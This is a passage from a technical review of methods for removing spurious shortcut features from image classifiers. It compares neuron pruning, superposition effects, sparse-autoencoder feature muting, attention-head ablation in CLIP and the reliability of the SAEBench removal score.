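| Both | 0 and −0.2 | −0.12 (was 1) | 0.16 (was 1) |

The cut leaves 36% of the spurious reading and 64% of the core reading. It also mixes the two features, so each reading now depends on both. The core feature now produces a reading of −0.48 along the spurious direction, where it used to produce none. The core reading used to be 1 whether or not the spurious feature was present, but now it is 0.64 without the spurious feature and 0.16 with it.

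If a class's logit is the sum of the two readings, each feature originally adds 1 to it. After the cut, the spurious feature adds −0.12 and the core feature adds 0.16. The cut nearly eliminates both the shortcut and the network's ability to recognise the class. Retraining the last layer can't repair this, because the one remaining unit carries both features in a fixed proportion. In a larger layer, retraining could use other units that carry the core feature.

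Subtracting the spurious reading along its own direction, as Zaigrajew and colleagues do, would remove the spurious feature completely and leave the core reading at 1. PCA-EGEM also works on directions instead of single units. Pruning one unit is this exact only if the spurious direction has an entry of 1 for that unit and 0 for all others, and no other feature uses the unit.

Zeroing several units reduces a feature's reading by a fraction equal to the sum of the feature's squared entries for those units. If a spurious feature is spread evenly over 100 of a layer's 2,048 units, each of those 100 entries is 0.1, and zeroing all 100 units removes the feature. A core feature spread evenly over the whole layer then loses only about 5% of its reading. The cut can therefore be fairly precise if the spurious feature is concentrated in a few units and the core features are not. If the spurious feature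 is spread over 1,000 units, removing it also removes about half of any feature spread evenly over the whole layer.

The sum is itself an approximation. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questions the assumption that each feature has a single direction, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work that found features with more complicated geometry. Even removing a direction rather than a unit may therefore leave part of a feature in place.

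### More features than units

A layer can have no more mutually perpendicular directions than it has units. Elhage and colleagues found that networks can store more features than this by giving them overlapping directions, which they call *superposition*. They trained networks to compress a list of artificial features into a smaller hidden layer and then reconstruct the list. Each feature was zero on a fixed share of inputs and had a random value on the rest.

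A network with two hidden units, given five features, stored only the two most important when all five were always active. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, the network stored four, in two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Rare features can share a unit because they seldom appear together. Suppose a unit stores one feature as a positive value and another as a negative value, and each appears independently on 1% of inputs. Sharing garbles the features only when both appear, which happens on 0.01% of inputs, whereas reserving the unit for the first feature would lose the second on 1%. But if each feature appears on 90% of inputs, sharing garbles both on 81%, which is worse than losing one feature on 90%.

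Another experiment had ten features of decreasing importance and five hidden units. As in most image classifiers, the units could not take negative values.

| Share of inputs on which each feature is active | Features stored | Units that carry only one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 5 |
| 20% to 50% | 6 | 3 |
| 15% | 7 | 2 |
| 12% | 7 | 1 |
| 5% to 8% | 8 | 0 |
| 4% or less | 10 | 0 |

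These are the best of 1,000 networks that Elhage and colleagues trained for each setting. In the last row, each feature uses two units, and five units form exactly ten pairs. Zeroing one unit would damage four features without fully removing any. Zeroing both units of a pair would remove the target feature but damage six of the other nine.

### What superposition predicts for artifacts and backgrounds

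According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. If so, a coloured patch that appears in only a few training images would probably share its units with unrelated features. Common backgrounds such as water or sky would be less likely to do so.

The results of Linhardt and colleagues fit this prediction, since pruning worked on the common corner mark in MNIST but not on the rare grey frame around mountain bikes. But the comparison is weak because the two tasks also used different networks and artifacts. A better test would train the same network several times, vary only the share of images with the artifact, and count how many units pruning has to remove each time.

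The prediction depends on correlation as well as frequency, because a spurious feature is by definition correlated with a class. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of features that always appeared together. When there was room, the networks put the two directions of a pair at right angles. With less room, they put them side by side, and with even less, they merged them into one direction that stood for both features. In a network with two hidden units and three such pairs, no pair merged when the features were active on 5% of inputs or fewer, but all three merged when they were active on 25% to 50%.

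A background that nearly always accompanies an object might therefore share its units with few unrelated features but still be hard to separate from the object. If the background and the object have distinct directions with a dot product of 0.6, even a cut exactly along the background's direction reduces the object's reading to 64% of its original value. If the two directions have merged, no cut in that layer can separate them. The puck and the rink may have merged in this way.

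Features that never appeared together tended to get opposite directions. A tag that occurs only in images of horses could therefore share units with aeroplane wings, and pruning those units would make the classifier worse at recognising aeroplanes, a class that never had the shortcut.

These predictions come from tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. Superposition is also only one possible cause of mixed units. Noise during training or a penalty on large activations can produce them even in a network with enough units for every feature.

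### Why units still line up with some features

If features took arbitrary directions, cutting a single unit would be no better than cutting a random mixture of units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Network Dissection* on the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, in a network trained to recognise scenes. They counted how many concepts had at least one matching unit, defined as a unit with an IoU above 4% for that concept. When they rotated the activations at random, as Darbinyan and colleagues later did with other networks, the number of concepts fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

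The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can undo it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, also describes retraining the later layers of a scene classifier, which reached 51.7% accuracy with rotated activations and 51.9% with the original ones. A network can therefore work about as well without recognisable units as with them, so its accuracy doesn't show how cleanly one can prune it.

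The test compares units only with random mixtures, so it doesn't show that a unit is the best direction for any particular feature. A mixture chosen to match the tag could match it better than any single unit. In a few cases, such as heads, a random mixture looked like a clean detector on the images that activated it most, although its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than a unit's.

Elhage and colleagues explain the partial alignment by the function that a layer applies to each unit separately, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. This function turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the original activations by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back restores (1, −1). The direction of a feature therefore affects what the network can compute with it. Giving a feature its own unit helps because the network can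 then set a threshold that filters out weak signals for that feature alone. Without such a function, every rotation would give an equally good network, and the units would have no special status.

Networks tend to represent a feature in a single unit, but they have too few units to do this for every feature, and making them larger doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that behave alike in independently trained networks. In image models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters, the number of such neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. A model with 15 times as many neurons would therefore have only about four to seven times as many shared ones, so their share of the total would fall. The shared neurons also became more selective as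 models grew, while the rest remained less selective.

Larger models have more clean units, but clean units make up a smaller proportion of the total. A shared neuron is unlikely to respond to a copyright tag found in only one dataset, since networks trained on other images would not have seen it. It is more likely to respond to printed text in general. Dravid and colleagues didn't test spurious features, so this is only an inference from their results.

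Even when a unit responds to only one feature, other units may respond to that feature too. In a 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues matched units in the last convolutional layer to 93 concepts. Several concepts, including aeroplanes and heads, had more than one unit.

### Splitting a mixed unit by its inputs

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, present a way to separate the features in a mixed unit. They start from the idea that each feature reaches the unit through different units in the layer before. For each of the 100 images that activate a unit k most, they compute how much each earlier unit i contributed:

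contribution of unit i = aᵢ · (rate at which aₖ changes with aᵢ)

The method then sorts the images into clusters by these contributions. Each cluster defines a *virtual* unit, and the method assigns a new image to the virtual unit whose typical contributions are most similar to its own.

In the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, one unit responded to both printed letters and orcas. Others responded to both lipstick and boars, or to both badgers and the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog. Someone who pruned the letters unit to stop the classifier from relying on a watermark would also remove evidence it uses to recognize orcas.

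Only a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 units looked clearly mixed, and Dreyer and colleagues judge most to be fairly pure. That is encouraging for pruning, but the count is uncertain because it uses only the 100 images that activate each unit most strongly, and so misses weaker responses to other features. The count also depends on how much more similar the images are within clusters than across the full set, as measured by CLIP. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* reports that a score based on this kind of improvement did worse in a user study than one based on how far the clusters' meanings diverge. CLIP can also separate images that share the feature a unit detects. One unit apparently detected triangular shapes, but CLIP divided its images into toy windmills and dogs' ears.

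By the same measure, ResNet-34, which has 512 units in this layer, may have less mixing than ResNet-101, which has 2,048. If a shortage of units were the only cause of mixing, we would expect more of it in the smaller layer. Dreyer and colleagues leave a proper comparison of architectures to future work.

They also leave the correction of classifiers to future work, and a repair based on virtual units could fail on the images that matter, those with both the spurious feature and the real one. Suppose the letters-and-orca unit gets a contribution of 2 from an earlier unit when there are letters and 3 from another when there is an orca. An orca picture with a watermark gives the contributions (2, 3), which are closer to the orca cluster at (0, 3) than to the letters cluster at (2, 0). A repair that silences the unit only on images assigned to the letters cluster would therefore leave the watermark's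 contribution in place. Cutting the connection from the earlier letters unit would remove that contribution and keep the 3 from the orca, but only if the earlier unit isn't mixed as well. Masks on individual weights allow this kind of cut.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) tried to measure how the mixing of features within a channel changes with depth. For each channel of a ResNet-50, they clustered the 50 image patches that activated it most. They then multiplied three scores, for how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match class labels, and how clearly each fits one written description. The combined scores were considerably higher in the last stage than in the stage before it.

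The first score can't distinguish a mixed unit from a pure one. Gupta and Kumar compare the separation of the clusters with that of randomly rotated copies of the same data, to find out how much separation arises by chance. But rotation preserves the distances between points, so the copies are separated just as well, apart from random variation in the clustering procedure. The result therefore depends mostly on the other two scores. Later layers may do better on the match with class labels simply because their units are more closely tied to classes. In a separate test, replacing part of an image with a patch that matched one of a channel's clusters raised the channel's activation more than control patches did. The clusters therefore reflect real responses, but the finding about depth is weak evidence that late layers are the worst place to prune.

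### No single layer holds the shortcut

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) describe another difficulty in choosing a layer. They divided four kinds of network into six blocks of layers each and trained them on two versions of the same data. In the *biased* version, a spurious feature nearly always matched the label, and in the *balanced* version it had no relation to the label. The feature was a handwritten digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, the background in Waterbirds, or gender in CelebA.

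They then built hybrid networks, in which some blocks learned from balanced data and the rest from biased data. To keep everything else equal, they trained each hybrid alongside an ordinary network from the same starting weights. For ResNet-18, biased data raised the error on balanced test images from 4.3% to 25.3% with the corner digits, from 2.1% to 18.2% on Waterbirds, and from 5.9% to 19.4% on CelebA. The table shows how much of this extra error disappears as each additional block, starting from the input, learns from balanced data.

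| Block added | Corner digit | Background | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 11.7% | −3.2% |
| 3 | 26.1% | 18.9% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 45.6% | 27.2% | 23.0% |
| 5 | 15.7% | 35.4% | 64.5% |
| 6 (last layer) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 6.2% |

No single block accounts for the whole shortcut. When Tsoy and Konstantinov trained just one block on balanced data, the largest reduction with the corner digits was 76.4%, for the fourth block of a ConvNeXt. The reductions for single blocks usually added up to more than 100%, so the blocks interact and the shortcut can't be divided neatly among them. The corner digit tended to have its effect earlier in the network than gender did, which fits Kauffmann and colleagues' success in pruning logo channels from an early layer. Architecture also matters. Together with the dataset, it explained more than 80% of the variation in where networks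 encoded the spurious feature.

The last layer stands out in the opposite experiment, where the early blocks learn from biased data and the later ones from balanced data. Training only the last layer on balanced data removed 67% to 88% of the extra error, depending on the dataset and network. Tsoy and Konstantinov interpret this to mean that the last layer underuses core features that the earlier blocks still provide. That interpretation agrees with the success of last-layer retraining, and it describes a problem that pruning alone can't correct.

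The study measures what blocks learn during training, not the effect of pruning a finished network. A shortcut that involves several blocks might still pass through a few units in one of them, and cutting those units could be enough to stop it. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that their measurements helped predict which blocks to freeze, or train at a different learning rate, to reduce a shortcut, but they didn't test whether the measurements can also predict where to prune.

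## Neurons compared with attention heads and sparse-autoencoder features

If pruning is imprecise because it cuts neurons, then cutting something else in the same network should remove more of the shortcut for the same damage. A fair test would keep the network, images and selection rule the same and change only what gets cut. Only one study in this section makes this comparison, using CLIP. The others cut attention heads or learned features without also cutting neurons, so they show how well an alternative works but not whether it works better than cutting neurons.

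### How a sparse autoencoder splits a layer

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to recover the overlapping directions of a layer's features from its activations. Its encoder turns the activations x into a longer list of feature strengths h, most of them zero. Its decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation of x:

x̂ = h₁·n₁ + h₂·n₂ + … + b

Here nⱼ is the direction of feature j and b is a constant. Ahsan and colleagues train theirs to minimise, on average over the images,

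‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(|h₁| + |h₂| + …)

with λ = 0.7. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second pushes strengths towards zero. To *mute* a feature, they set hⱼ to zero before decoding, which subtracts hⱼ·nⱼ from the reconstruction. The classifier's original last layer then works from that reconstruction.

In the two-unit layer from the previous section, the spurious feature has the direction (0.8, 0.6), the core feature has (0.6, −0.8), and both are present with strength 1. If the autoencoder has found exactly these directions, the loss for each feature is (1 − h)² + 0.7·h, where h is the autoencoder's estimate of the feature's strength. This loss is lowest at h = 0.65, so the autoencoder underestimates both strengths. The missing 0.35 goes into the reconstruction error, x − x̂, which one can discard or add back after muting.

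| Treatment | Spurious reading | Core reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Zeroing unit 1 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Reconstruction with nothing muted | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Muting the spurious feature, error discarded | 0 | 0.65 |
| Muting the spurious feature, error added back | 0.35 | 1 |

Muting a sparse-autoencoder feature is far more precise here than zeroing a neuron, whether the autoencoder's reconstruction error is discarded or added back. Discarding the error weakens the core feature, while adding it back leaves some of the shortcut in place.

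The autoencoder may not find the right directions, though, and its sparsity penalty can favor merging features that occur together. On an image with both features, using two separate directions gives a total loss of 1.16. A single direction halfway between them gives 0.87, because the penalty on one strength of 1.06 is smaller than the penalty on two strengths of 0.65 each. An autoencoder may therefore learn a combined feature for "waterbird on water" alongside separate features for the bird and the water. Muting the water feature would then leave the shortcut working on the most common images, and muting the combined feature would remove some of the information about the bird.

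### Muting 1% of the features

Ahsan and colleagues applied their autoencoder to the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 and AlexNet. They ranked its features by their correlation with the presence of the shortcut, then muted the top 1%. They computed the correlations on equal numbers of labelled images from each of the four groups, which keeps a feature for the bird itself from ranking high. The ranges below cover experiments with 25 to 200 labelled images per group.

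| Worst-group accuracy | Original network | 1% of features muted | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 82.9–83.6% | 78.4–83.4% |
| ResNet-50, skin lesions | 33.5% | 74.6–74.9% | 20.6–73.0% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 41.2–50.7% | 56.0–58.4% |
| AlexNet, skin lesions | 38.6% | 52.8–58.9% | 47.0–66.1% |

Muting needed few labels. On ResNet-50, 25 images per group worked as well as 200. On the skin lesions, labelled images of only benign lesions were nearly enough, giving 74.3%. AlexNet gained more than ResNet-50 on Waterbirds but started much lower, and last-layer retraining helped it more.

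These are large gains for a method that leaves the classifier's weights alone, but they don't show that autoencoder features are better to cut than neurons. Ahsan and colleagues base their claim that muting neurons would ruin performance on earlier work about mixed units, not on a test. When Wu and Wang pruned a backdoored network, it lost little clean accuracy, although a backdoor is probably easier to separate than a background. A simple way to run the missing test would be to rank ResNet-50's 2,048 units by the same correlation, zero the top 20, and keep the same last layer.

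A second gap is that Ahsan and colleagues report no control in which they mute random features. Accuracy rose sharply as they muted the first features, then stayed level until they had muted over 70%. They take this as a sign of stable separation between the shortcut and the core features. It could also mean that the classifier relies on only a few features, so muting most of the others has little effect, whichever ones they are. Muting the same number of random features, about as active as the chosen ones, would distinguish these explanations. The paper's table of results also omits the autoencoder with nothing muted, which would show how much the reconstruction alone changes the classifier's answers.

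### Features, random features and neurons in CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compared sparse-autoencoder features with neurons in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on each of the 12 layers of a CLIP image transformer, expanding 768 activations into 49,152 features. CLIP classified the images by matching them with class names, so there was no last layer to retrain.

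In each layer, they selected every feature whose contrast score for the spurious attribute was above a threshold τ. They tried many values of τ on validation images and kept the best under each of two rules. The *strict* rule jointly maximizes overall and worst-group accuracy. The *relaxed* rule prioritizes worst-group accuracy and allows accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4%. They then zeroed the selected features and repeated the procedure with the layer's original activations, which they call neurons.

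The table gives worst-group accuracy in the best layer for each treatment. In this version of CelebA, the task is to recognise gender and the spurious attribute is blond hair.

| Test | Original | Selected features | Random features | Selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.43% | 24.61% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.43% | 36.60% | 22.59% | 22.43% |
| CelebA, strict | 77.78% | 81.11% | 77.78% | 78.89% |
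| CelebA, relaxed | 77.78% | 86.67% | 78.89% | 80.56% |

On CelebA, neurons produced about a third of the gain that features did under the relaxed rule. The percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 images, which would mean 5 more images classified correctly with neurons and 16 more with features. On Waterbirds, neurons produced no gain. Even with features, CLIP still misclassified most of the worst group, although the task has only two possible answers.

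On Waterbirds, pruning neurons did not change worst-group or overall accuracy at all in any of the 12 layers. Removing many neurons would almost certainly have changed some predictions, so the search probably settled on values of τ that selected few neurons or none. If so, the result means that no set of neurons passed the rule on the validation images. It doesn't show how much of the shortcut a larger cut would have removed, or how much accuracy would have been lost.

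These "neurons" are also a poor substitute for the units in the rest of this report. They appear to be the 768 coordinates of the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. No nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero, acts directly on each coordinate, so the coordinates are less likely than ordinary units to line up with features. Comparing against neurons inside the fully connected layers would be fairer and might well narrow the gap.

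The random control is weak for a different reason. A typical image patch activated only 300 to 700 of the 49,152 features, so most randomly selected features are inactive on any given patch. A random selection would therefore leave accuracy almost unchanged even if it didn't matter which active features were chosen.

The best layer depended on the shortcut. On Waterbirds under the relaxed rule, features from the standard type of autoencoder reached 33% to 37% in three of the middle layers but no more than 25% in the last four. On CelebA, layer 9 was best. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds separate best in earlier layers, before they mix with other features, while local features such as hair separate best in later layers. Tsoy and Konstantinov's results don't fully fit this explanation, because the corner digit tended to have its effect before the background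 did.

Part of the advantage of autoencoder features comes from their number. When Joseph and colleagues amplified individual components in the last layer, about 12,000 features gave them control over roughly 550 of 5,000 concepts, while 192 neurons, a quarter of the 768, gave them control over about 50. The neurons therefore controlled more concepts per component. But someone removing a shortcut needs a component that corresponds to it, and a larger set is more likely to contain one.

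They also muted 495 features linked to writing, about 1% of the total, to stop CLIP from reading misleading words placed in photographs. Accuracy on three sets of such photographs rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.7 points. They did not compare this with muting neurons. Kauffmann and colleagues had removed the effect of a logo on another version of CLIP by pruning a few channels, so removing a shortcut based on writing may not require an autoencoder.

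### Cutting attention heads

An attention head is much larger than a neuron, so if size were the main source of imprecision, cutting heads should work worse than cutting neurons. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested cutting heads in three sizes of CLIP. The network's final representation of an image is a sum of contributions from its heads and fully connected layers, so one can directly calculate how much each head favours one class over another.

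Yeo and colleagues used only images whose background doesn't match the bird. For each image, they found the head that contributed most to the difference between the two class scores. They classed a head as spurious if it was the top contributor clearly more often in images that CLIP got wrong than in those it got right. They replaced each spurious head's output with its average over the dataset, and found that using zero instead made no difference.

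The same comparison links some attention heads to correct answers. In these heads, the full method also amplifies signals that distinguish the two kinds of bird, using descriptions of the differences generated by a language model.

| Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Spurious heads ablated | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
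| Bird signals amplified | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

Ablation alone added 7 to 13 points and raised average accuracy by about 3 points in each network. In ViT-L/14, the gain came from ablating a single head. Amplification helped more than ablation in all three networks, which agrees with the evidence from last-layer retraining that networks underuse core features they already have. The random control combines ablation with amplification, so it doesn't show the effect of ablating random heads alone.

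Ablating a component as large as an attention head can therefore work if the head links the spurious feature to the class rather than representing the feature itself. Yeo and colleagues found that the heads they ablated for Waterbirds seemed to link the background to the type of bird, while other heads represented the background. Ablating the linking heads reduced CLIP's ability to name the background much less than ablating the others did. Ablating only the linking heads would help when a feature is spurious for one class but core for another. Yeo and colleagues found no such division for gender and occupation, where the same heads represented gender and linked it to occupation.

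These results still don't show whether heads or neurons are better to prune. Yeo and colleagues left the fully connected layers out of their search, partly because those layers have little direct effect on the output. Their gains also can't be compared with those of Joseph and colleagues, because the original networks had very different worst-group accuracies, 44.5% to 50.3% for Yeo and colleagues and 22.43% for Joseph and colleagues.

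### Two kinds of learned feature

There is also more than one kind of learned feature. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) uses a *cross-layer transcoder* instead of an autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs the activations of one layer, whereas a transcoder is trained to reproduce the outputs of a network's fully connected layers. Each of its sparse features is computed from the input of one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer and later ones. The connections between features form a *concept circuit*, a graph of which features influence which others.

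To repair a CLIP classifier on Waterbirds, Chen and colleagues extracted one circuit from training images with water backgrounds and another from images with land backgrounds. They assumed that features in both circuits identify birds and that features in only one represent the background. They set the presumed background features to their mean values and left the trained last layer unchanged.

| Treatment | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
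|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| Concept circuits | 95% | 71% |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 99% | 53% |
| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 97% | 56% |
| Random active features | 100% | 22% |

On this test, the transcoder gained 23 points and the standard autoencoder gained 5, although both had the same number of features, sparsity and selection method. Pruning learned features instead of neurons therefore does not guarantee precision.

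However, Chen and colleagues report only two of the four groups. Their random control, drawn from highly active features, pushed the classifier strongly towards "landbird". A cut that pushed it towards "waterbird" would raise accuracy on waterbirds on land without removing the shortcut, and would probably lower accuracy on landbirds on water, which the table omits. Accuracy on landbirds on land did fall by 3 points.

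The selection rule can also remove features of the birds themselves. Most training images with water show waterbirds, so a feature for webbed feet could easily appear only in the water circuit, and the rule would remove it as background. Balancing waterbirds and landbirds on each background before extracting the circuits would reduce this risk.

Researchers can also use the same circuits to find shortcuts that nobody has named. Chen and colleagues look for features that strongly influence a class but are rarely active in its images. In an ImageNet transformer, they found graffiti for freight cars and feeders for hummingbirds, the same shortcuts that Neuhaus and colleagues had found with principal components. But the rule doesn't flag influential features that often appear with the class, such as water behind ducks, so the method works better for occasional shortcuts than for common backgrounds.

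### The spurious correlation removal score

Because autoencoders vary so much, researchers need a way to tell which ones separate features well. The *spurious correlation removal* score, part of the SAEBench test suite for language models, uses a planted shortcut to test this. Researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as texts in which every doctor is a man, then ablate the N autoencoder features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. A higher score is supposed to indicate a better autoencoder.

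In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked this assumption in three ways. He first scored one autoencoder five times with different random seeds. With N = 10, the scores averaged 0.174, and two single scores would have to differ by at least 0.031 for the difference to be reliable. With N = 500, the required difference was 0.086.

He then scored four autoencoders repeatedly during training. With N = 10, two of them scored lower as training went on, and with N = 500, scores generally declined. Taken at face value, these results would mean that training makes an autoencoder worse.

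The third check used artificial activations built from known features to measure how closely each of 35 autoencoders matched those features. The table gives the rank correlation between the closeness of that match and the removal score.

| Features ablated (N) | Correlation with the true match |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 |
| 50 | −0.31 |
| 100 | −0.15 |
| 500 | −0.64 |

Even with N = 10, a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, scored lower than 11 of the 35 autoencoders. This is possibly because a perfect autoencoder uses only one feature for the spurious attribute, so the other nine ablations remove something else, while a poor one may spread the attribute over all ten. The correlation at N = 10 also ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin varied the artificial data. He recommends that researchers stop using the score.

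His experiments weaken the inference that an autoencoder must have isolated the true spurious feature if muting its features reduces a shortcut. That inference could be drawn from the accuracies that Ahsan and colleagues and Joseph and colleagues measured, but his experiments don't cover image classifiers and don't cast doubt on the accuracies themselves. The number of features someone has to mute also depends partly on the autoencoder, just as the number of neurons depends on the network.

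For images, people can check features more directly by looking at the pictures that activate them. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) adapted parts of SAEBench to measure whether features learned from different representations correspond, then checked the resulting score against human judgments. Participants saw images that strongly activated one feature and had to pick out its counterpart. Their odds of choosing correctly were 1.5 times as high for high-scoring pairs as for low-scoring ones. People could test a removal score in a similar way, by judging whether the features that score highly for removing a watermark respond only to watermarks.
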